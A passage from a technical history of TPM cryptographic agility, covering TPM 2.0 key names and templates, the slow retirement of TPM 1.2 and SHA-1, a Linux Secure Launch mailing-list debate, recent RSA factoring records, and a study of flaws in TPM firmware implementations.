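The platform's firmware requests a new set of banks, but the TPM applies the change only at the next restart, because a bank that started partway through a boot would lack the earlier measurements.

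### Names that include the hash

Software addresses a loaded key by a handle, a 32-bit number that the TPM assigns. In TPM 1.2, one byte showed the type of object and the other three were random or came from a counter, so the handle did not depend on the key's contents. The proof of authorisation did not cover the handle, so malware between an application and the chip could redirect a command to another key with the same authorisation secret.

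TPM 2.0 gives every key a name that depends on its contents:

Name = identifier of H || H(public area)

The public area holds the public key, its algorithms and the rules for its use. H is a hash function chosen by the key's creator. With SHA-256, the name is 34 bytes long and starts with 00 0B. The TPM includes the name when it checks a command's authorisation, so the check fails if another key is substituted. When a certificate authority checks that an AK is in the same chip as a certified endorsement key (EK), it ties its encrypted challenge to the AK's name.

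Since the identifier is part of the name, nobody can mistake a SHA-1 name for a shortened SHA-256 name. But changing the hash gives the key a new name even if the public key stays the same, so any list that approves keys by name would need a new entry.

Arthur and Challener report long discussions about how users could find out exactly which algorithms a key uses and which ones protect it, now that algorithms can vary. Suppose a parent key that uses 128-bit AES protects a signing key on the curve P-384. The signing key has a strength of about 192 bits, but an attacker who has copied the encrypted file from the disk needs to break only 128-bit AES. TPM 2.0 therefore also computes a *qualified name*, a hash that covers the key's name and the names of all its ancestors. A verifier who knows the public areas along this chain can check every algorithm in it.

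### One attestation key, two algorithms

To create a key, software fills in a template, which is a public area with the public key left blank. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 2* (2013) sets out the structures of TPM 2.0. Here is a typical template for an AK, once for RSA and once for elliptic curves:

| Field | RSA | Elliptic curve | Changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
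| Key type | RSA (0x0001) | ECC (0x0023) | Yes |
| Hash for the name | SHA-256 (0x000B) | SHA-256 (0x000B) | No |
| Attributes | 0x00050072 | 0x00050072 | No |
| Authorisation policy | Empty | Empty | No |
| Symmetric cipher for child keys | None (0x0010) | None (0x0010) | No |
| Signature scheme | RSASSA (0x0014) | ECDSA (0x0018) | Yes |
| Hash for signatures | SHA-256 (0x000B) | SHA-256 (0x000B) | No |
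| Size | 2,048 bits | Curve P-256 (0x0003) | Yes |
| Extra parameter | Exponent: default | Key derivation: none | Yes |
| Public key | One blank number | Two blank coordinates | Yes |

Each version is 24 bytes long. The attributes are single bits that restrict what the key can do. Here they mean that the TPM generated the key, that the key can never leave the chip, and that it will not sign outside data that imitates a TPM's own statements. These attributes make it an attestation key, and they are the same for both algorithms. An application can switch from RSA to elliptic curves by changing the template and keeping its logic, though it must also be able to read a different kind of public key and signature.

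Moving the elliptic-curve key to SHA-384 would change both hash fields from 0x000B to 0x000C. A careful designer would also pick the curve P-384, since a longer hash adds little security if the key remains the weaker part.

The signature scheme of an ordinary signing key can be left blank, and the caller then names one with each request. An AK is a restricted signing key, which must have a scheme, according to a rule that the change history in *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* lists under revision 101. Malware on the computer therefore cannot ask an AK created for SHA-256 to sign its next quote with SHA-1.

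### Deriving keys from a primary seed

In TPM 1.2, all parent keys descended from a single storage root key kept in the chip, which was always a 2,048-bit RSA key. If TPM 2.0 had kept this design, a chip that supported several algorithms would have needed room for a permanent key for each one.

TPM 2.0 stores primary seeds instead of finished keys. There are separate seeds for the manufacturer's endorsement of the chip, for the owner's storage and for the platform's firmware. When software sends a template and asks for a primary key, the TPM

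1. feeds the seed and the template into a function that stretches them into a long stream of random-looking bits
2. turns these bits into a private key of the requested type
3. calculates the public key and fills in the blank field

The second step is quick for an elliptic-curve key because almost any number in the right range can serve as the private key. The TPM multiplies a fixed point on the curve by this number to get the public key. An RSA key takes much longer to create because the TPM must find two primes. About one in 355 odd numbers of 1,024 bits is prime, so the TPM may test several hundred candidates for each prime.

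The same seed and template always produce the same key, so the TPM can discard a primary key to free memory and derive it again later. Changing even one attribute of the template produces an unrelated key. One endorsement seed can therefore produce both an RSA and an elliptic-curve endorsement key, and neither has to occupy permanent storage.

The manufacturer's EK certificate covers one particular public key, so software has to use exactly the template that the manufacturer used, or it will derive a key without a certificate. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG EK Credential Profile for TPM Family 2.0* (2024) standardises these templates. In principle, a seed could also produce keys for an algorithm invented after the chip left the factory, but the TPM's firmware would need code for that algorithm, and somebody would have to certify the new key.

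### How software chooses an algorithm

A TPM 2.0 never picks an algorithm or proposes another, so descriptions that sometimes call its algorithms negotiable are misleading. An example of negotiation is a browser connecting to a website, where the browser sends a list of the algorithms it supports and the server picks one.

The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 3* (2014) defines the commands software uses to find out what a TPM supports and to request a key. With TPM2_GetCapability, software can list the chip's algorithms, the curves it supports and the PCR banks now active. The algorithm list includes RSA but not the permitted key sizes. To check whether a particular size is supported, software uses TPM2_TestParms, which tests a set of parameters without creating a key. Software then sends a template describing the key it wants, and the TPM either creates that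 key or returns an error code.

If a program requests a 3,072-bit RSA key from a TPM that supports RSA keys only up to 2,048 bits, the TPM rejects the request rather than creating a smaller key. The developer has to decide whether the program should then give up, try an elliptic curve or use RSA-2048.

The risk of a downgrade therefore lies in the software. The TPM normally doesn't sign its answers to capability queries, so malware between the program and the chip could remove SHA-256 from the list. If the program then falls back to SHA-1 without warning, the attacker has chosen its hash. A remote verifier is better protected because the AK's public area shows its algorithms, the signature on a quote identifies the scheme and the hash, and the signed data names the PCR bank. The verifier can reject anything too weak, regardless of which algorithms the program on the other computer detected.

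### Library, registry and profile

A TPM could in theory comply with the main specification and support hardly any of the algorithms that PC software needs. The Trusted Computing Group's page *TPM 2.0 Library* describes the specification as a "library specification", a set of functions that documents for particular kinds of device can draw on. The registry lists only two entries that every TPM must implement, the number for "no algorithm" and a general object type for data and HMAC keys. Neither is a specific hash, cipher or signature algorithm.

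| Document | What it determines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Library | Commands, structures and how algorithms work within them | The fields of an elliptic-curve template |
| Algorithm registry | Identifiers and references | SHA-256 is 0x000B |
| Platform profile | What a kind of device must support | Which hashes and curves a PC's TPM needs |

The division between the library and the platform profiles allows a chip for a car to differ from one for a PC, and it lets the Trusted Computing Group require a new algorithm on PCs without imposing it on other devices. It also adds a step to every change, because a PC maker can rely on an algorithm only when the profile requires it. For example, according to the change history in the group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (2025), the group revised the library in September 2016 but did not update the profile's tables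 of commands, algorithms and curves to match until May 2017.

Arthur and Challener recall that the group hoped TPM 2.0 would be the last major TPM specification. By version number, it has been so far, since all eight versions of the library that the Trusted Computing Group lists between March 2013 and March 2026 are TPM 2.0. The group also had the more ambitious hope that a designer could build a TPM with any algorithm "without changing the specification", but this has been possible only for algorithms that resemble the existing ones.

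Adding a hash function to TPM 2.0 is easier than adding a new kind of key. Every hash function takes an input and produces a digest, so the Trusted Computing Group can give a new one a number and a digest length, and the existing commands will work. For a key, the identifier in the template determines which fields follow. A key size and an exponent follow 0x0001, and a curve follows 0x0023. The group therefore has to revise the library specification to define the fields for each new type of key. It did so in March 2026 for ML-DSA and for ML-KEM, a post-quantum algorithm for exchanging keys, and also had to add new signing commands.

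### What the redesign left fixed

A 16-bit identifier can name an algorithm that a given chip does not have. The manufacturer decides which algorithms to include. Adding one later requires a field upgrade, which replaces the TPM's own firmware, and enough memory on the chip. The specification gives software a standard way to request SHA-384, but a chip without SHA-384 will return an error.

Manufacturer certificates are also outside the scheme. The manufacturer signs a certificate for the EK at the factory, using an algorithm it chooses. With TPM 1.1b, the certificate came on the computer's hard disk, and many companies erased it when they installed their own software. TPM 1.2 therefore added permanent memory, usually about 2 kilobytes, that could hold the certificate. The TPM treats the certificate as plain data, so it can neither convert it to a new algorithm nor sign a replacement on the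 manufacturer's behalf. The manufacturer can issue a new certificate after the sale, but it must first recognise the chip remotely, usually by having the chip prove that it holds the old EK. An attacker who can break the EK's algorithm can fake that proof.

The key that protects field upgrades is the hardest to replace. Before installing new firmware, a TPM uses a public key already in the chip to check the manufacturer's signature. The library includes optional commands for field upgrades but leaves the method to manufacturers, who may put the key and the checking code in read-only memory. An attacker who could forge the signature could install firmware that reveals the primary seeds and therefore every key derived from them. A TPM can therefore offer post-quantum signatures to the computer's software while still using RSA to verify its own firmware.

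## 2014 to 2026: How long TPM 1.2 chips stayed in service

PC makers began selling machines with TPM 2.0 about a year after the Trusted Computing Group published the specification in March 2013. Microsoft's Surface Pro 3 tablet, released in June 2014, was an early example. TPM 1.2 remained on sale alongside TPM 2.0 for years, and most owners got rid of the old version only when they replaced their computers.

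Dell's support page *TPM 1.2 vs. 2.0 Features* shows that the company adopted TPM 2.0 gradually. On PCs running Windows 8 and 8.1, Dell supported TPM 2.0 only on a few tablets and detachable models. It did not offer the new version across its business range until spring 2016. Windows 8 could use a TPM 2.0 only with SHA-1, so people who bought these early machines still relied on the old hash even though their chips supported a replacement.

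### Microsoft's requirements of 2016 and 2021

In spring 2016 Microsoft told manufacturers that new Windows 10 devices would have to include TPM 2.0 from 28 July. It planned to enforce this through its hardware certification programme, according to CIO's *Microsoft is boosting security through hardware in Windows 10 PCs, phones* (2016).

According to Microsoft's *TPM recommendations*, the rule covered only new models and existing models that got a major hardware change, such as a new processor. A manufacturer could therefore keep building last year's laptop with TPM 1.2, and nobody had to change a PC already sold. The TPM stayed optional on most editions of Windows Server 2016 and on IoT Core, a small version of Windows for embedded devices. CIO's *Microsoft makes Windows 10 hardware change for PC security* noted that some Windows laptops still had TPM 1.2 when the rule took effect. The last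 new TPM 1.2 machine is therefore hard to date. The last office PCs with TPM 1.2 were probably built a year or two after the rule took effect, once manufacturers had replaced their 2016 models, and the last servers and industrial computers with it were probably built later.

Dell and other manufacturers sold some PCs in this period with chips that ran either TPM 1.2 or TPM 2.0, depending on the firmware installed. Owners could switch between the two, so they could stop using SHA-1 without buying new hardware. Dell shipped its Windows 10 machines in TPM 2.0 mode, but warned customers installing Red Hat Enterprise Linux that they might have to change the mode from 1.2 to 2.0 themselves. Switching requires clearing the chip because the two versions store keys in incompatible formats, so anyone who uses BitLocker has to suspend it first or have the recovery key ready.

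Windows 11, released in October 2021, was the first version of Windows to support only PCs with TPM 2.0. Microsoft explained that "PCs of the future need this modern hardware root-of-trust", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Shut Out of Windows 11*. Windows 10 still ran with TPM 1.2 or no TPM at all, and Microsoft provided free security fixes for it until 14 October 2025, according to Microsoft's *Enable TPM 2.0 on your PC*.

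### What the surveys counted

The best public figures come from Lansweeper, a company whose software inventories business computers. It checked its customers' machines against the requirements for Windows 11. The 2021 survey covered 60,000 organisations, according to Neowin's *Huge survey of professional PCs shows majority just aren't ready for Windows*. Tittel's *Business PC Survey Sez Under Half Are Windows 11 Ready* gives the exact split. For 2023, Lansweeper used data from about 33 million Windows devices.

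| Workstations in the TPM 2.0 check | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 52.55% | 74.80% |
| Failed | 19.26% | Just under 9% |
| No compatible TPM, or TPM turned off | 28.19% | 16.44% |

The share that passed in 2022 was 64.6%, as OnMSFT's *Lansweeper's survey shows that 43% of Microsoft devices still can't run Windows* reports.

The share that failed is the closest these figures come to a count of TPM 1.2 chips, since it presumably consists of machines with a working TPM of an older version. It is too high to the extent that it includes switchable chips in TPM 1.2 mode, and too low because TPM 1.2 chips turned off in the firmware settings would fall into the last row. The share fell by more than half in about two years. At that pace, roughly 3% of business workstations would still fail at the end of 2026, though this ignores any rush to replace PCs before free support for Windows 10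 ended.

Lansweeper's customers are organisations that manage their computers with inventory software. Home PCs and small firms may well have older hardware.

About 5% of physical servers failed the check in 2021, compared with 19% of workstations. A year later, only 2.35% of physical servers passed, according to BornCity's *Lansweeper Windows 11 Readyness-Test*, and almost no virtual servers had a TPM at all. Most physical servers therefore had no TPM or had never turned it on, which did not surprise Lansweeper because Windows had never required one. The low failure rate in 2021 is not evidence that servers were better equipped than workstations.

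### What kept the old version alive

Software written for TPM 1.2 does not work with a TPM 2.0. Every TPM 1.2 command starts with a tag, usually 00 C1, while TPM 2.0 commands start with 80 01 or 80 02, and almost everything after the tag differs too. A TPM 2.0 returns an error when it receives a TPM 1.2 command.

Moving software had been awkward even between chips of the same version. Pirker and Haas (2024), in *A Brief Reflection on Trusted Platform Module Support*, recall that PC vendors supplied their own TPM 1.2 software libraries, and that a program written for one vendor's library would not compile with another's without changes. One open-source library needed a special case for one vendor's chips to find out how many PCRs they had. For TPM 2.0, developers had to start again with new libraries. Dell's client for one-time passwords used the TPM on machines with version 1.2, but ran without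 it on machines with version 2.0.

Operating systems were a larger obstacle for companies. Dell lists what each one needed:

| Operating system | Support for TPM 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Windows 7 | None, except 64-bit versions on some machines |
| Windows 8 | SHA-1 only |
| Windows 10 | Yes |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux | Basic kernel support from 7.3, and a preview of the user tools in 7.4 |
| Ubuntu | From 16.04 |

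Many companies still used Windows 7 in 2016. Microsoft had planned to end support in July 2017 for Windows 7 and 8.1 on PCs with Intel's then-new Skylake processors, but after criticism it allowed another year. A company that bought such a PC for Windows 7 generally needed its TPM in 1.2 mode, even if the chip could run TPM 2.0.

Moving to TPM 2.0 also brought little benefit, and someone who only wanted an encrypted disk would have noticed no difference. Dell lists BitLocker, measured boot, Intel's Trusted Execution Technology and Microsoft's Credential Guard as working with both versions. Directions on Microsoft (2016), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, also reported that many Windows features worked with the older TPM.

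Industrial equipment lasts longer than office PCs, and so do its operating systems. Microsoft supports Windows 10 IoT Enterprise LTSC 2021, an edition for such devices that does not require TPM 2.0, until January 2032. Certification probably also slowed replacement, though there is less evidence for this. Pirker and Haas date the first certified TPM chip to the end of 2009, more than four years after the attack on SHA-1. A certificate covers a particular chip with particular firmware, so a customer who had to buy certified products could not treat the switch to TPM 2.0 as a routine update.

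Vendors phased out support for TPM 1.2 at different times. Red Hat deprecated it in version 8 of its Linux distribution, released in 2019. VMware discontinued support in 2022 with version 8.0 of ESXi, its software for running virtual machines, though the installer only warns about a TPM 1.2 chip and then continues. Intel removed TPM 1.2 from the specification of its Trusted Execution Technology in 2023.

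### The Secure Launch debate

In February 2026, Linux kernel developers were still arguing about whether a new feature, Secure Launch, should support TPM 1.2. Secure Launch lets Linux use Intel's Trusted Execution Technology (TXT) and AMD's equivalent. Ordinary measured boot starts its chain of measurements at power-on, but with TXT a processor instruction starts a new chain on a running machine. The processor enters a known state, resets certain PCRs and measures the software about to take over, so a verifier needs to trust much less of the firmware that ran before.

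Companies had used Secure Launch for more than a decade as out-of-tree patches, which they had to add to each new kernel themselves. Its developers wanted to move it into the official kernel.

The firmware decides which PCR banks are active, and Secure Launch has to handle each one. It can extend a register with a real measurement, or *cap* it by extending it with a dummy value that matches no software. A verifier learns nothing from a capped register, but malware cannot misuse it as it could a register that had never been extended. On a TPM 1.2, or a TPM 2.0 whose only active bank uses SHA-1, capping the SHA-1 registers would leave no measurements at all. To support these machines, the kernel needs SHA-1 code that runs very early in startup.

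The developers posted the ninth version of their patches in May 2024, and reviewers objected to the SHA-1 code within a day. One reviewer, Eric Biederman, asked whether they had considered the version of SHA-1 used in Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. That version recognises and blocks inputs made with the known collision attacks. Daniel P. Smith, one of the developers, answered that they used the SHA-1 already in the kernel and that improving it was beyond their efforts. In *x86*, a mailing-list thread about the patch, Gleixner (2024) wrote that anyone who wants to get "secure" code into Linux should have an interest in a SHA-1 that is not broken, and that maintainers may reject code on technical grounds alone if it is known to be broken.

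Garrett (2024), a security developer, defended the patch in the same thread. He said that NIST permits SHA-1 until 2030 and that its most serious known weaknesses do not seem to apply to this use. He thought anyone who could use SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256, should do so, but felt the critics were arguing against supporting hardware that people had. Jarkko Sakkinen, who maintains the kernel's TPM driver, thought it would be better not to add anything new to Linux for SHA-1 or TPM 1.2. Sakkinen (2024) argued that Git had to support old data, but Secure Launch was a new feature, so kernel developers could choose what it would support.

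Smith had given a further reason in August 2024: Intel's specification for TXT allows SHA-1, so Secure Launch must support it to comply. Eighteen months later, after trying out the code, Biesheuvel (2026), who maintains the kernel's code for starting from modern PC firmware, returned to the thread to question this. As he understood it:

- Intel's specification had not covered TPM 1.2 since 2023.
- The version of the GRUB bootloader that the developers had adapted for Secure Launch did not support TPM 1.2 either.
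- With a TPM 2.0, the specification allowed SHA-1 only if the chip supported no other hash.
- The proposed code did not measure anything into SHA-384 banks. It only capped them.

If the code entered the kernel in 2026, he expected it to reach a long-term support release by 2027. Such releases get fixes for years. He did not want Linux to include new code that was "basically obsolete on day 1".

Cooper (2026), who works on the Xen hypervisor, replied three days later and conceded the main point, that the developers did want to support TPM 1.2, because users wanted to stop maintaining out-of-tree patches. He argued that Intel's specification does not determine which machines manufacturers support. Three-year-old hardware is usually still under full support, and a Linux distribution can reasonably be expected to run on it. He also asked what Linux would gain by refusing. The TPM library already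 handled both versions and the kernel already contained SHA-1, so leaving out TPM 1.2 support would make the kernel slightly smaller but no simpler. Secure Launch would then fail on some processors still under support, as well as on older systems.

Biesheuvel replied by asking whether any three-year-old hardware had shipped with a TPM 1.2. The next day he said that the code looked fine and its complexity did not worry him. He worried about having to support it long after anyone seriously used it, and about getting a bug report from the "last remaining TPM 1.2 user" with no machine to reproduce the fault on. The startup code for x86 processors supports so many ways of booting that developers already find it hard to test. He also doubted that many owners of such old systems would install a new kernel. If the real purpose was to help existing users, he wanted the developers to say so instead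 of citing Intel's specification.

Biesheuvel had the better argument about hardware. A PC model introduced in 2023 needed TPM 2.0 to get Microsoft's certification. Servers had more freedom, but Cooper did not name a recent one with TPM 1.2. Cooper's case looks stronger for TPM 2.0 machines on which only the SHA-1 bank is active, but TPM 2.0 chips in PCs also support SHA-256, and many owners could turn on that bank in the firmware settings. That leaves the users of old TPM 1.2 machines, and nobody in the exchange said how many there were.

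Cooper was right that supporting SHA-1 takes little code. The developers kept it in version 16 of the patches, posted in May 2026, with ten added lines, mostly to include code that the kernel already has. In the accompanying note, Smith (2026) still bases his argument on Intel's guide. He writes that if the firmware has activated a SHA-1 bank and the launch configuration includes it, Secure Launch must record measurements there, and that anyone who distrusts them can ignore the bank or cap it. He does not mention TPM 1.2 or the users of the old patches in the note.

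### What the old chips cost in security

A TPM 1.2 can record a boot only with SHA-1, so a verifier has to accept the risk of prepared collisions in the software it approves. For most owners, this is a smaller danger than running an operating system without security fixes. A PC that fails the TPM 2.0 check cannot officially move to Windows 11, and free fixes for Windows 10 have ended. But the TPM was often not the only obstacle. In Lansweeper's 2023 survey, 32.43% of workstations had a processor that Windows 11 does not support, a larger share than lacked a suitable, active TPM.

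TPM 1.2 also allows 1,024-bit RSA keys. Factoring such a key's public modulus reveals the private key, and in September 2026 the public record for factoring rose twice in 16 days. In *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, a note on one of the prime factors found, Gudipati (2026) credits Eric Lu with the first result, which broke a record from February 2020. Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, announced the second on his own page, *RSA-896*.

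| Size of number | Date | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | February 2020 | 2,700 core-years on ordinary processors |
| 862 bits | 3 September 2026 | 13.5 GPU-years |
| 896 bits | 19 September 2026 | About 30 GPU-years |
| 1,024 bits | Not yet done publicly | About 2,000 GPU-years (estimate) |

*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) describes how Weis had Anthropic's Claude model adapt existing factoring software for graphics processors. The job took ten days, which works out at roughly 1,100 processors running at once. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports Weis's view that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with graphics processors in data centres. A commenter on Hacker News also attributes to Weis a figure of 2,000 GPU-years, which would take 10,000 processors about ten weeks.

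They would need ten weeks for every key. In a post quoted on the same forum, Lu put the cost of his factorisation at about $400,000 at market prices. At the same price per processor, factoring a single 1,024-bit key would cost nearly $60 million. An organisation with idle processors would pay far less, but it would still need a strong reason to attack that particular key. The price is also likely to fall. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, have since found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit keys.

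Researchers have also forged 1,024-bit RSA signatures without factoring anything, using 1,380 core-years of computing. But Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "RSA"*, notes that the attack works only on unpadded signatures. TPM 1.2 pads its signatures, so the attack does not apply.

The most important keys in a TPM 1.2 are longer than 1,024 bits. Its endorsement key and storage root key have 2,048 bits, and the specification requires identity keys, which sign quotes, to be at least as strong. By the usual formula for the best known factoring method, factoring a 2,048-bit key would take about a billion times as much work as factoring a 1,024-bit key. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the rumours of late November 2026 that an AI model had broken RSA altogether were false. Factoring a 1,024-bit key would therefore not let anyone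 forge a quote. The keys at risk are ordinary ones that an application created in the chip, perhaps years ago, to log in to a company network or to sign documents. The chip can create a 2,048-bit replacement, but somebody has to find the old key first and issue a certificate for the new one.

### Twenty-one years after the attack

The Trusted Computing Group took eight years after the February 2005 attack on SHA-1 to publish a replacement for TPM 1.2. Microsoft required the replacement in new PC models three years later, and free support for the last version of Windows that ran on the old chips ended nine years after that.

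| Milestone | Date | Years since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| First published version of TPM 2.0 | March 2013 | 8.1 |
| Surface Pro 3, an early PC with TPM 2.0 | June 2014 | 9.3 |
| TPM 2.0 available on all Dell business PCs | Spring 2016 | About 11 |
| Microsoft requires TPM 2.0 in new PC models | July 2016 | 11.4 |
| Windows 11 requires TPM 2.0 | October 2021 | 16.7 |
| Intel's TXT specification drops TPM 1.2 | 2023 | About 18 |
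| Free support for Windows 10 ends | October 2025 | 20.7 |
| Secure Launch patches for Linux still include SHA-1 | May 2026 | 21.3 |

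## 2014 to 2025: How TPM 2.0 chips handled changes of hash and key size

TPM 2.0 chips went through several small changes of algorithm before the large one to post-quantum signatures. Between 2015 and 2025 the Trusted Computing Group added a longer hash, a larger elliptic curve and longer RSA keys to its requirements for PCs, and began to withdraw SHA-1. These changes were an easy test of the agile design because the library specification already had fields for all of them, so none needed a new kind of key or a new command.

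### Dates in the PC profile

In its December 2025 draft of version 1.07 of the platform profile for PCs, the Trusted Computing Group notes the version in which most requirements changed:

| Profile | Date | Change for PC TPMs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | January 2015 | SHA-1 and SHA-256 required |
| 1.03 | May 2017 | AES with 256-bit keys required |
| 1.04 | February 2020 | SHA-384 and curve P-384 required |
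| 1.05 | September 2020 | RSA-3072 required |
| 1.06 | February 2024 (public draft) | SHA-1 optional, RSA-1024 discouraged |
| 1.07 | March 2026 | SHA-1 and RSA-1024 forbidden, SHA-512 required |

The draft gives no starting version for SHA-256, presumably because the first profile already required it. It also does not date version 1.05, but *Compliance with specification*, a page from the open-source firmware project Dasharo, gives 4 September 2020. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Guidance Helps Businesses Verify Quantum-Safe Hardware Claims* dates version 1.07 to March 2026.

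The December 2025 draft marks SHA-1 "Not Allowed", and the published version very likely does too. The Trusted Computing Group's *Errata for TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile for TPM 2.0* (2026) correct several other entries in the published table of algorithms but make no correction for SHA-1. They also state that an algorithm missing from the table is optional, so deleting SHA-1's row would not have banned it.

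Laboratories that certify TPMs under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, use a separate document called a protection profile. The change history in the Trusted Computing Group's *Protection Profile PC Client Specific TPM* (2025) shows that this document usually changed after the PC profile did. It added RSA-3072 and AES-256 in September 2021, a year after the PC profile required RSA-3072 and more than four years behind it on AES-256. It dropped SHA-1 on 3 December 2025, slightly ahead of the PC profile. Certified chips can probably still include SHA-1, because the new version also covers chips built to the 2019 revision of the library, for which the 2020 PC profile required SHA-1.

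Longer RSA keys strained the hardware most. Private-key operations should take about 3.4 times as long with RSA-3072 as with RSA-2048. The Trusted Computing Group warned in its 2024 draft that the longer keys also take longer to generate, leave less room for other keys, and make software move keys in and out of working memory more often. A PC's TPM had to be able to store at least seven keys permanently, but it needed room for only two RSA-3072 keys. If software tries to store a third, the chip may return an error, though it should still accept a 2,048-bit key. If a developer changes only the key size in a template, the program could therefore work in testing but fail on a customer's machine.

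### What the chips supported

The best evidence about actual chips comes from a Czech study, *TPMScan* (Svenda, Dufka and colleagues, 2024), which examined 78 versions of TPM 2.0 firmware from six makers: AMD, Infineon, Intel, Microsoft, Nuvoton and STMicroelectronics. Over seven years, the researchers gathered data from several hundred computers, including university machines, a test cluster and volunteers' PCs. They had to treat the chips as black boxes because manufacturers do not publish the source code.

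Their main tool asks a TPM which algorithms it supports, then generates 1,000 keys and 1,000 signatures of each kind and times the operations. This takes tens of minutes on a TPM that runs as firmware on the main processor and up to ten hours on a separate chip. The team ran it on 61 of the 78 versions:

| Algorithm | Required in PCs since | Versions that support it |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-1 | 2015, until 2024 | 100% |
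| SHA-256 | 2015 | 100% |
| Curve P-256 | 2015 | 98% |
| Curve P-384 | February 2020 | 41% |
| SHA-384 | February 2020 | 28% |
| SHA-512 | March 2026 | 0% |

These percentages count each firmware version once, however many PCs run it, so they are not market shares. Many of the versions are older than the requirement, so the percentages also don't show that most makers ignored the profile. The stated library revision was 1.16, from 2014, for 35 of the 78 versions, and 1.59, from 2019, for only three. Even so, a company with PCs of mixed ages could not have obtained a SHA-384 quote from all of them in 2023.

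Some makers added SHA-384 quickly. Intel's firmware has supported it since the series released with its 2020 processors, the same year as the requirement, and one Nuvoton version with SHA-384 was certified that year. The team did not list Infineon among the makers that supported it. By November 2024, the datasheet for Infineon's SLB 9672 chip included SHA-384, P-384 and RSA keys of up to 4,096 bits (Infineon, 2024).

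Support for RSA-3072 took longer to reach some machines. An AMD laptop processor launched in June 2023 contains Pluton, a security processor designed by Microsoft that can act as a TPM. Microsoft's firmware for it still did not support RSA-3072 almost three years after profile 1.05. The firmware's stated library revision was an older one, so Microsoft may never have promised support for the longer keys.

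Certification gives a more regular measure of the delay. Svenda and colleagues found 85 certificates for TPM 2.0 products and recorded which revision of the library each product followed:

| Library revision | Published | PC profile based on it | First certified chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.38 | 2016 | May 2017 | 2018 |
| 1.59 | 2019 | September 2020 | 2021 |

Both times, certified chips appeared two years after the library but only about a year after the PC profile. Much of the delay therefore came before chip makers had a final list of required algorithms. These figures exclude Intel's and AMD's firmware TPMs because neither company had certified one.

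A chip can support a new key size while its own identity still depends on an old one. The SLB 9672 can create RSA-4096 keys, but it comes with endorsement keys (EKs) only for RSA-2048, P-256 and P-384. The PC profile allowed this, since version 1.05 required makers that install EK certificates to provide one for RSA-2048 and one for P-384, but made one for RSA-3072 optional. A verifier that needs a stronger identity can use the P-384 key if its software supports elliptic curves.

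### Weak code behind valid identifiers

An algorithm identifier shows which algorithm a TPM is supposed to use, but not whether the manufacturer implemented it well. Svenda and colleagues tested the implementations by looking for patterns in the keys and signatures the chips produced.

For RSA, Svenda and colleagues compared the leading bytes of the two secret primes. Programs choose primes in slightly different ways, and about 1,000 keys are enough to identify the method from the pattern. Infineon changed its method twice and Intel three times, while the other makers' patterns stayed the same. Svenda and colleagues call this rate of change surprisingly high. Five changes across 78 versions do not seem like many, but the test detects only changes that affect the choice of primes. The public certification documents they inspected did not explain any of the five.

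One of Infineon's changes fixed a flaw called ROCA, which researchers published in 2017. Infineon's code chose primes with so much structure that an attacker could factor the public key. The certificates had not prevented this. The chips' EKs seem to have been unaffected, because Infineon generated them on other equipment at the factory and then loaded them into the chips. The two EKs that the team had from affected versions did not show the flaw. Creating a key outside the chip gives attackers another place to steal it, but here it meant that the faulty code did not generate the most important key.

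The worst new leak was in elliptic-curve signatures. To sign a message with ECDSA, the TPM picks a secret random number *k*, computes a value *r* from it, and then computes

s = (e + r·x) / k (mod n)

Here *e* comes from the message's hash, *x* is the private key and *n* is a fixed number belonging to the curve. The signature consists of *r* and *s*. Anyone who learns *k* can solve this equation for *x*, so *k* must be unpredictable in every signature.

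The team could check this because they had made the test keys exportable. They exported each private key from the chip and solved the equation for *k*. In three versions of Intel's firmware, the last 32 bits of *k* always had the value 1. Each signature therefore revealed 32 bits of information about a 256-bit key. Eight signatures supply 256 bits, and the team's attack recovered the key from nine. An earlier attack on some of the same firmware, TPM-Fail, needed about 1,300 signatures and precise timing of each.

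The nine signatures can be old ones. Intel's later firmware does not have the flaw, but an update cannot change signatures that a PC has already sent out, so the owner also has to replace the key. Intel had not disclosed the problem, and Svenda and colleagues could not tell whether it had fixed the code deliberately or by accident. They also found that several Nuvoton versions leaked information about *k* through the time they took to sign. TPM 1.2 did not require chips to support elliptic curves, so these leaks were in code that TPM 2.0's more flexible design had added.

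Even a correct implementation of an algorithm may not do what another program expects from its identifier. The Trusted Computing Group changed how a TPM computes ECDAA, a signature scheme for anonymous attestation, in revisions 1.35 and 1.36 of the library but kept the same identifier. Some chips that claimed to follow the older revision 1.16 already used the new calculation. Two Nuvoton versions produced ECDAA signatures that did not seem valid under any published revision, which suggests that hardly anyone used the scheme. The group made ECDAA optional in profile 1.05, and Nuvoton then removed it from its firmware, a small-scale precedent for removing SHA-1.

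Two members of the team, Lacko and Švenda, moved from studying the chips to studying the software that uses them in their 2026 paper on measurements during Linux startup.

### A new hash outside the chip

A TPM with a SHA-256 bank is of little use if the rest of the PC produces only SHA-1 digests. The firmware, the bootloader and the operating system all need code for the new hash. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) covers the firmware's part of this work, and a separate profile covers the chip.

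The event log needed a new format too. The old one had room for a single SHA-1 digest in each record, while the new one, known as the crypto-agile format, can hold several:

| Field | Old record | New record |
|---|---|---|
| Number of the register | 4 bytes | 4 bytes |
| Type of event | 4 bytes | 4 bytes |
| Number of digests | None | 4 bytes |
| SHA-1 | 20 bytes | 2-byte identifier and 20 bytes |
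| SHA-256 | None | 2-byte identifier and 32 bytes |
| Length of the description | 4 bytes | 4 bytes |
| Total before the description | 32 bytes | 72 bytes |

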